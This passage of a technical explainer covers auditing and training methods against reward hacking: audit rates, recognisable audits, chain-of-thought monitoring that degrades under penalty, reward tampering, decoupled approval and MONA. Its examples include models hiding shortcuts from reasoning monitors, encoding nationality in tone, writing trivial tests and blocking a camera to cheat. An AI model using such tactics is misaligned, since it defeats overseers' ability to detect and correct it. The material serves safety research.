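If $d$ is no higher than $a$, no penalty is large enough, because auditors then penalise honest answers at least as often as misleading ones. This can be true of one type of error even when auditors do well on average. Suppose there are no false alarms, and auditors catch 90% of invented statutes but only 5% of misleading omissions. At an audit rate of 2%, deterring invented statutes takes a penalty of $55g$ and deterring omissions takes $999g$, so a penalty of $100g$ would deter only the invented statutes.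 The policy would switch from inventing statutes to making misleading omissions, and the auditors would report that misleading answers had almost disappeared.

### Why rare, large penalties make training noisy

A large fine may deter a person who has never paid it, but a policy with no information about the audits changes only in response to the rewards it receives. If a batch contains ten misleading answers and the audit rate is 2%, there is an 82% chance that auditors check none of them, in which case the update makes all ten more probable. At the break-even penalty, each audited misleading answer produces a correction 49 times the size of the usual gain $g$, in the opposite direction. The reward from a misleading answer then averages zero relative to an honest one, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} \times 50g = 7g$.

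Such a correction also makes everything else in the penalised answer less likely, including any polite opening or useful question about where the tenant lives that came with the invented statute. These side effects average out over many audits, but at a 2% audit rate that takes a long time. False alarms also cause equally large corrections against honest answers.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty. If seven answers to a prompt earn the same reward and the eighth is penalized for misleading, the eighth receives a signal of −2.47 whether the penalty is $49g$ or $4{,}900g$. If the misleading answer escapes the audit, it receives +2.47 however small $g$ is. In this case, GRPO reinforces misleading on average unless auditors catch it more than half the time.

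Ordinary differences in reward between answers make the case less extreme. If $g$ is a fifth of the usual spread within a group, an unaudited misleading answer gains about 0.175 while a caught one still loses 2.47, so the audit rate has to be at least 6.6%, whatever the penalty. A developer can avoid this limit by applying the penalty after the division, but keeping the penalty at full size brings back the noise. More frequent audits with smaller penalties are usually better where the developer can run them. If the developer can run only a few audits, they are more useful for discovering what the policy does than for deterring it.

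### How many conversations to audit

To discover a behaviour, auditors have to see it at least once. If it occurs in a share $f$ of conversations, the probability that $n$ random conversations include at least one case is $1-(1-f)^n$. For a probability of 95%,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For harmful advice aimed at 2% of users, as in the experiment with susceptible users, this gives 149 conversations. A behaviour aimed at 0.1% of users would take 2,995. These sample sizes are the same whether the product has a million users or a billion, provided that the sample is random and each conversation comes from a different user.

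The calculation also assumes that the behaviour appears in every conversation with the targeted users and that auditors always recognise it. If they recognise it 44% of the time, the number of conversations needed rises to 339. False alarms are a much bigger obstacle. With a false alarm rate of 10%, auditors would wrongly flag about 15 of 149 conversations even if the model behaved perfectly, so one more flag would be little evidence of targeting. Auditors would flag 10% of all conversations if there were no targeting and 10.7% if there were. A test that wrongly reports targeting 5% of the time and detects real targeting 80% of the time would need about 12,000 conversations, and the developer would have to know the auditors' normal false alarm rate precisely.

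The number falls sharply if the developer can guess which users the model targets. Among 12 conversations with susceptible users, the same auditors would flag at least four about 85% of the time if the model targeted those users, and less than 3% of the time if it did not. A second auditor with better evidence can then recheck the flagged conversations, which takes much less work than rechecking every conversation.

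### Audits that a policy can recognise

Everything so far assumes that a misleading answer is as likely to be audited as any other. Developers may want to concentrate audits on standard test questions, because these have answer keys, or on prompts that look dangerous. Suppose such prompts make up 5% of the total and receive 90% of the audits. With an overall audit rate of 2%, auditors check 36% of those prompts and only 0.21% of the rest. A policy that can recognise the heavily audited prompts can answer them honestly and mislead elsewhere. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed $474g$ instead of $49g$.

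The sample size also becomes misleading, because only about 15 of the 149 audits would fall on ordinary conversations. The chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 2% of those conversations would be 26%, not 95%. If all the audits went to recognisable prompts, the chance would be zero at any sample size.

The policy can learn this without understanding audits, because training will teach it to treat the two kinds of prompt differently if their rewards differ. But some models also consider who might be watching. In one example published by OpenAI, a model told not to use code in its calculations considered whether anyone could tell if it did, noted that its function calls were visible, and decided to obey. In another, a model working on an impossible coding task speculated about hidden tests and whether they would catch its plan. The first example suggests that monitoring can deter a model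 that expects it, and both suggest that a model might act differently where it expects none.

As with test questions for raters, developers can protect the deterrent calculation by choosing audits at random from real conversations after the policy has answered. Extra audits of high-risk prompts are still worthwhile if they are added to the random ones, but the developer should then calculate the deterrent from the random rate alone. If 2% of conversations are audited and half of those audits are random, the random rate is 1% and the penalty needed on ordinary prompts is $99g$.

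### Checks that only measure and checks that train

The policy gets no direct reward for evading a check that is used only for measurement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, that judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it and showed no sign of a problem, while the panel's scores peaked around the middle. The panel's scores revealed the problem partly because its members were better judges, but also because no answer had ever been rewarded for scoring well with them.

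The researchers also found a cheaper measurement that needs no other judge. They sampled answers from the policy with a rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the policy learned to follow the rubrics, but under the weak judge it stopped shrinking midway through training. In all four main runs, the measurement had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. If a developer added the measurement to the reward, the policy would be trained to raise it too.

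A mistake at Google shows what can happen when a check becomes part of training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

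Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left undisclosed rose from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the check, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

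Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty led a model to cheat while its written reasoning described solving the problem properly. A plausible explanation is that the starting model seldom wrote about cheating, so openly describing it moved the policy further from that model and incurred a larger penalty. The standard RLHF objective contains the same penalty, so leaving the reasoning out of the reward model's input doesn't fully shield it from training pressure.

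Even without a penalty on the reasoning, the check may weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they do. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could improve the second. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this kind of monitoring promising but fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

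Developers also apply selection pressure to a check when they act on its results. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a policy with some hidden fault, and a held-out check catches 80% of the faulty ones without false alarms. A developer who retrains until a policy passes will accept 18 faulty policies for every 10 sound ones, a fault rate of 64%. This pressure is much weaker than training on the check, because each attempt takes a whole run and gives the new policy no information about why the last one failed. The developer can do better by finding and removing the cause of a failure, such as a lenient judge or a missing criterion, and then testing the new policy with prompts that weren't used in the repair.

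## Training methods that remove the reward for influencing raters

Audits and penalties deter only influence that someone detects. Another approach changes the training so that influencing a rating earns the policy no reward, whether or not anyone notices. Researchers at DeepMind developed the two main methods, decoupled approval and MONA. Both build on an analysis of when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its own reward.

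### Tampering and the incentive to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper with this process at several points.

| What the agent changes | Example | Equivalent in a feedback pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The program that computes the reward | Using a bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code, to set the score | Overwriting stored scores |
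| The feedback that shapes this program, or the people who give it | Avoiding a user who would correct a mistaken reward | Altering labels, or making raters easier to please |
| The information the program receives | A self-driving car using a GPS bug to appear to have arrived | Deleting an error from the log that a rater reads |

The definition excludes what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward without interfering with it. For example, a policy may repeat a keyword because the reward model overrates it. Methods that prevent tampering do not correct this flaw in the reward model.

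One of the paper's examples is a gridworld, a simulated board where an agent moves between squares. The agent's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

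Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives by tracing paths from the agent's decision to its reward in a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects like the one Carroll and colleagues used. In the gridworld, one path runs from stepping on a switch, through the reward function, to later rewards. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a path does not prove that the incentive exists. The lack of a path rules the incentive out, but only if the diagram includes every arrow. If a scripting flaw in the rating page lets an answer alter the stored labels, a diagram of the rating system might omit that path.

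One way to break the path is to have the agent judge its plans by its present reward function, so that changing the function later cannot make a plan look better. This can backfire if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later actions, because its best plan is then to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues address this with an agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid the correction, and in the gridworld it ends up gathering diamonds.

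Ordinary RLHF already has some of this protection. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains on it, so the policy gets no reward for how its answers affect the next reward model. But the keyword in Hahm and colleagues' work spread without any such reward, so removing the incentive does not prevent every harmful effect that a policy has on its feedback.

### Decoupled approval

Suppose an agent's action can corrupt the rating of that same action. Ordinary training then reinforces the action for the rating it corrupted. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by rating a different action from the one the agent takes. The rating is an approval score, which means the rater's judgement of an action including its later consequences. Each training step works as follows:

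1. In situation $s$, the policy samples an action $a$, and the agent carries it out.
2. The policy samples another action $k$ independently, from the same probabilities. The agent does not carry out $k$.
3. The rater gives $k$ an approval of $\delta(s,k)$. If $a$ tampered with the ratings, the recorded value is $\delta(s,k) + c$.
4. Training adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the recorded value.

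With learning rate $\eta$, the update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\delta(s,k) + c\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

The corruption $c$ depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$, so its average contribution is a product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

The second average is always zero because the actions' probabilities sum to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Tampering therefore adds noise to training but does not push it in any direction.

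An example in the paper has two actions. The honest one deserves an approval of 1, and the tampering one deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating the system records. Suppose the policy chooses each half the time, and let $\theta$ be the log-odds of choosing the honest action. The gradient of the judged action's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is then +0.5 when the rater judges the honest action and −0.5 when it is the tampering one.

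| Action taken | Action rated | Recorded approval | Push towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | +0.5 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | −5.0 |

Ordinary training always rates the action taken, so only the top and bottom rows occur. The average push is then −2.25, which is towards tampering. With decoupling, all four rows are equally likely and the average push is +0.25, the same as if tampering were impossible.

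However, the noise greatly increases the number of ratings needed. The pushes have a standard deviation of about 3.7, so it takes about 220 ratings for the typical error in their average to fall to 0.25, whereas a single rating would be enough without tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering affects all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the ratings of that action in particular. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the rater is judging the tampering action. If the policy tampers with probability $q$, the average recorded approval is $10q$ for tampering and 1 for honesty, so training favours tampering when $q$ is above 10% and honesty when it is below. The researchers suspect decoupling can still work when such actions are rare enough, but have not proved it.

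The experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The system stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The table shows the results for one task, using policy gradients for both approval methods.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
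| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The tampering detector ended 98% of episodes for an agent that was not trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to nudge each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval needed no detector, and the rater did not try to recognise tampering. The remaining 6% is probably accidental collisions, since an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks moved them equally often.

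Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Approval already accounts for later consequences, so Uesato and colleagues trained each action only on its own approval. Tampering fell from 78% to 18%, and the agent stopped seeking out the blocks and tampered only when the blocks were on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed the reward for this remaining tampering. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human raters.

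### MONA

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to stop an agent from learning plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get dishonestly. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

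Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the forecast. Suppose a step that disables a safety check has an immediate reward of −0.1 and raises later rewards by 5. Ordinary training gives the step a credit of 4.9. MONA gives it −0.1 plus the forecast, and an overseer who sees no use in disabling the check will not forecast enough benefit to make up the difference. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the plan as cheating. In the causal diagram, MONA removes the paths from an action to later rewards but keeps the path to the overseer's opinion of the current step.

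Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for each test its program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on separate tests of its programs.

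The second task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model rewrote each application without the nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the rewarded decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the best possible average without nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA reached about that level, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

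The monitor may have had little to do with this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still hid it in the tone of the text. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third task was a gridworld in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but if the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that always cheated at the start, which shows that it can remove the behaviour as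 well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### When forecasts depend on results

The overseer in the gridworld was ideal, because its forecasts came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced it with a learned overseer, whose score was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of cheating. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether a learned overseer would prevent cheating in a fully trained agent.

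Basing the forecast on actual results can bring the cheating back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model read the rewritten application and make the decision, then scored the rewrite on the result. The model being trained once again hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrite, this time to steer the frozen model.

This is compatible with the result from the simulated shop, where Liang and colleagues made a chatbot more honest by collecting ratings after the outcome. In the shop, the outcome measured was whether the customer got a suitable product, which is what the designers wanted. The loan task rewarded decisions that matched a biased record, so a forecast based on those results passed the bias on. Feedback based on outcomes is therefore only as good as the measure of the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues recommend forecasts for plans with several steps,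 and other methods for a single misleading answer.

### What the methods cover in language-model training

In the simplest form of RLHF, a policy writes one answer and gets one score. MONA would change nothing in this case, because there is no later reward to remove. Decoupled approval would add little when raters compare two answers, because anything that raises a rater's opinion of both answers equally cancels out.

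Neither method helps with the invented statute in the tenant example. The statute raises the rating of the answer that contains it, and the rater has to read that answer in order to rate it. Rarity helped in the example with $q$, but it would not help here, because the statute can mislead the rater every time that answer is rated. MONA has the same gap, since the policy is still rewarded for making the current step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy in individual answers.

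These methods are more useful for agents that act before anyone rates them. Suppose a coding agent can run a command that raises every stored rating. Isolating the rating system is the first defence, but if isolation fails, decoupled approval still gives the command no credit on average. A person could also rate each command before the agent runs it, but the agent would have to wait for each rating.

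MONA is more relevant to long conversations. Suppose flattery in the first reply lowers that reply's score by 0.1 but raises the scores of the next five by 0.2 each. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training over the whole conversation rewards the flattery with +0.9, while MONA rewards it with −0.1 plus the forecast. The forecast must come from someone who does not count a more agreeable user as progress, because a forecast of the user's later thumbs-up votes would bring the reward back to +0.9.

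| Behaviour | Decoupled approval | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| A command raises every stored rating | Removes the reward, on average | Removes it only if the benefit comes in a later step |
| Early flattery raises a user's later ratings | Removes the reward if each reply earns only its own approval | Removes it if the forecast ignores the user's later votes |
| A persuasive false answer wins its own rating | No effect | No effect |
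| A keyword appears mainly in better answers | No effect | No effect |

There seems to be no published test of decoupled approval on a language model. The closest evidence comes from *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), where "wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Models answered questions and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in the other the prompts were the same but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. A significant part of the grade inflation disappeared when the grade no longer affected the reward, which supports breaking that link. The models could inflate their grades while improving at the task, so rising accuracy is weak evidence that the grades aren't inflated.

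### Foresight, cost and long tasks

The main objection to MONA is that overseers can reward only the steps whose value they can foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have forecast a low value for it, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to find such a move. They also prove that if each forecast equals what an expert would go on to achieve, a policy that always picks the best-scoring step does at least as well as the expert and can do better.

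In the camera gridworld, agents with quite noisy forecasts could still do the task without cheating if the researchers let them optimise over more than one step. Developers could also use a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders in a market on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could usually detect and fix cheating. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 make that advice less convincing for agents with similar access.

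Both methods also need many ratings. Uesato and colleagues trained their agents for roughly 100 million steps with an automatic rater. At a dollar per judgement, human ratings for every step would have cost about $100 million. Decoupling also makes each judgement harder, because the rater has to imagine the results of an action that never happened. The researchers note that other approval-based methods have learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. They also suggest asking for approval of larger decisions, such as where a robot should go, instead of each motor movement. Developers of language models could train a reward model to supply the approval, but the policy could then exploit that model's errors.

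Larger steps reduce the number of judgements needed in long tasks, but they give the agent room to tamper within a step. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 tool calls to finish a job. Forecasting the value of every call takes 200 judgements per attempt, while judging only the finished work takes one. Dividing the job into ten stages requires ten judgements, but the agent could then tamper with a test early in a stage and collect the reward when the stage ends. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within it. They expect this limit to be severe for very capable agents.

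A deeper objection, which Farquhar and colleagues credit to the researcher Richard Ngo, is that a model trained without rewards for long-term plans may still learn to pursue them, for example because of a character or goals it acquired from other parts of its training. They concede the point and claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would add.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives reason to take the objection seriously. It turned safety gridworlds into text and found that frontier models cheated in several of them without any training on the tasks. Further training of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not correct this, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before they had tried the safe one. Assigning credit to individual actions more precisely did not help, and neither did prompts that encouraged exploration. The study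 did not test MONA or decoupled approval. But changing the rewards cannot reinforce a safe strategy that the model never tries, so developers may first have to teach that strategy by example.
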